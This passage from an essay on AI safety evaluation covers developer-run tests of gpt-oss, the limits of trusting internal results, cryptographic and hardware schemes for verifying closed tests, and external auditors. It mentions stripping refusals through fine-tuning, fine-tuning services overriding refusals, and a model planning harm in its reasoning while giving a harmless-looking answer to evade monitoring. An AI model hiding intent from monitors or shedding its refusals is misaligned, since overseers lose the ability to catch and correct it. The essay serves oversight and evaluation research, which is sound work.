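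Developers also have unfinished versions of their models. OpenAI ran its tests on a near-final version of gpt-oss, early enough that it could have changed its plans if the results had been worse. It also tried another way of teaching gpt-oss to hack, using solutions produced by a predecessor of o3, but this didn't work. Outsiders never had access to that predecessor.

A developer with access to several related models can investigate why a model scores as it does. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology data used to train gpt-oss, but had not done so for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. To find out whether the cut had made gpt-oss less dangerous, the researchers removed the refusals from both models and compared them. Gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data had apparently achieved little.

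That result doesn't contradict the research Tse and colleagues cite in favour of filtering, in which developers tried to remove the dangerous material instead of reducing it. An outsider could not have run OpenAI's comparison because it required retraining o4-mini.

Developers also have better access to specialists. For the test on protocols that aren't online, OpenAI asked biologists with doctorates to write down procedures they had used in the lab. They submitted more than 100, and OpenAI kept the best 52 and used three questions on each. Twelve other experts then answered one question per protocol to provide a human score. Such a test is expensive to make, and developers have good reason to keep it private.

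Even so, all the study's biology tests were in question-and-answer form. They can show that a model recognises a mistake in a procedure, but not that a novice could carry out the procedure with the model's help. A laboratory trial would test that more directly. Developers are better placed than volunteers to pay for such a trial and arrange the supervision it needs, but OpenAI's evidence on gpt-oss did not include one.

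A closed model's developer can use usage records to learn which attacks matter outside a test, then design new tests around those attacks. Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse of similar closed models as a rough guide to what people may be doing with open ones, though most records of that abuse belong to the closed models' developers.

A closed model's developer can also test the model together with its filters and account monitoring, and fix any of them for every user at once. The system then needs retesting, because a new filter may block one attack but miss another. But some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service, and Tse and colleagues note that this can override the model's refusals even though the weights never leave the company.

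An open-weight developer has some of the same advantages until it publishes the weights. During a period of restricted access, like the one before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, it can watch how people use the model and change its safeguards. It has to finish this work before release, whereas a closed model's developer can continue it for as long as the model is in service.

### Why internal results are hard to trust

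Most public information about the safety of AI models comes from their developers' own tests, as Whitehead reports. A developer that finds a serious problem may have to delay a product, so it has a reason to prefer reassuring results. In the gpt-oss study, the same company, OpenAI, built the model, designed the attack, set the threshold and decided whether to release the weights. In 2025 Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results had contributed to that decision. In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026, they say instead that the results led them to believe the release would do limited new harm. There is no sign that they distorted the results, and they are frank about the study's limits, but nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the whole evaluation to check the results.

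Developers also choose what to publish. A company can run many tests and report only those on which its model did well, as DeepSeek may have done in its report on V4 Pro. Tse and colleagues want developers to publish more about how they monitor models that reason at length before answering. In particular, they want to know whether monitoring covers all of the reasoning or only the final answer, because a model could plan something harmful in its reasoning and still give an answer that looks harmless.

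Small mistakes are hard to correct without the test records. Wallace and colleagues describe the margins of error in their hacking results as 95% intervals, but according to their footnote, the intervals run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which makes them 90% intervals. True 95% intervals would be somewhat wider, but a reader would need the results of the individual attempts to calculate them.

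It can also be unclear which version of a model a developer tested. OpenAI says the near-final version of gpt-oss in its study had similar abilities to the released one, but warns that the study's scores are not exactly comparable with those in the model card, which come from the final version. Anyone who doubts the similarity can test the released weights. Users of a closed model can't do this, so they might never find out if its developer tested one version and served another.

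### Proving what happened in a closed test

A 2026 proposal would let outsiders verify more of a closed test without immediately seeing the weights. It adapts a practice from ordinary software, where some makers publish enough information for anyone to confirm that a program was built from a particular list of components. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, is closed and its developer reports an attack success rate of 31%.

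The developer publishes a checksum of the exact system as part of Heron's name, so any change to the system produces a new name. A user can't calculate the checksum without the files, but she can send the service a prompt from the published test and see whether she gets the recorded answer. This works only if the same prompt always produces the same answer. Many current systems would fail this check even when nothing about them had changed, because processing prompts in batches can alter the answer.

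The developer can make a sealed recording of a test by running it inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer designed to stop even the machine's owner from interfering. The hardware signs a record of which system ran, with checksums of the inputs and the complete transcript. The developer can't remove embarrassing answers from the transcript or substitute another model without leaving evidence.

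**Later disclosure.** The developer places a copy of the system in escrow and sets a date or condition for disclosing it, which the developer can't change afterwards. One suggested condition is that public models have overtaken Heron on every risk the developer tracks. After disclosure, outsiders could check the copy against the original checksum and repeat the test.

Each step leaves some room for cheating. A service could recognise prompts from the published test and send only those to the version the developer tested. Sealed recording covers only what happens inside the protected environment, so a developer could try ten sets of questions elsewhere and record only the set with the best results. An outside party could prevent this by choosing the questions after the developer has published the checksum. Everyone also has to trust the hardware, which may have flaws.

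Frequent updates are a more ordinary problem. The checksum has to cover Heron's filters and standing instructions as well as its weights, or the developer could change how the system behaves without changing the checksum. But if every small repair counts as a new version, the published test results will soon apply only to an old one. The developer would need rules about which changes require a new test, such as those Tse and colleagues propose.

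The condition for disclosure could also take a long time to meet. Open-weight models may catch up sooner on general ability than on hacking, and lagging on a single risk would keep the system in escrow. By the time outsiders could repeat the test, many users might have moved to newer models. Even a late check would give developers a reason to be honest, since someone could eventually expose a false result.

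A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it, could provide some evidence sooner. The developer would prove that the model with the published checksum produced a particular answer, while keeping the weights secret. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the model, so it may be practical only for a sample of answers. The proof also wouldn't show that the questions were good or that the judge scored the answers correctly.

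Casper and colleagues describe related methods for proving how a developer trained a model. These could support a developer's claim that it filtered its data in a certain way, which testing the finished model can't establish directly.

### External auditors

An auditor with access to a company's systems could check many of these things without publishing the weights or dangerous test questions. On 3 December 2026, the White House met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had all signed the Trump administration's AI accord. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor model safety.

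By the same date, they are to announce how they will introduce internal controls, including some to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

The commitments Reuters lists do not specify how much the auditors will see or whether they will publish their findings. An auditor who only checks that a company followed its own procedures could approve a test with a badly chosen threshold. An auditor who can inspect the raw records, choose some of the questions and run the model could find out whether the published results are right. Access is already a problem for outside evaluators, according to Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*.

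Independence will be difficult too, because each company will hire the people who check its work. METR's experience with gpt-oss suggests it would help to give auditors the right to see the risk thresholds before testing starts and to publish their conclusions without the company's approval, with only dangerous details and genuine trade secrets removed. Whitehead reports that Gray Swan says it already controls the findings of its public evaluations and funds them itself.

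The agreement could also improve the testing of open-weight models, since Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have released some. Their auditors could examine retrained copies before the weights come out. The Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai are not among the six companies. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) said in August that the US government's separate voluntary review programme also apparently left out open-weight models. CAISI has assessed some Chinese open-weight models anyway, but it tested GLM-5.2 after the weights were already public.
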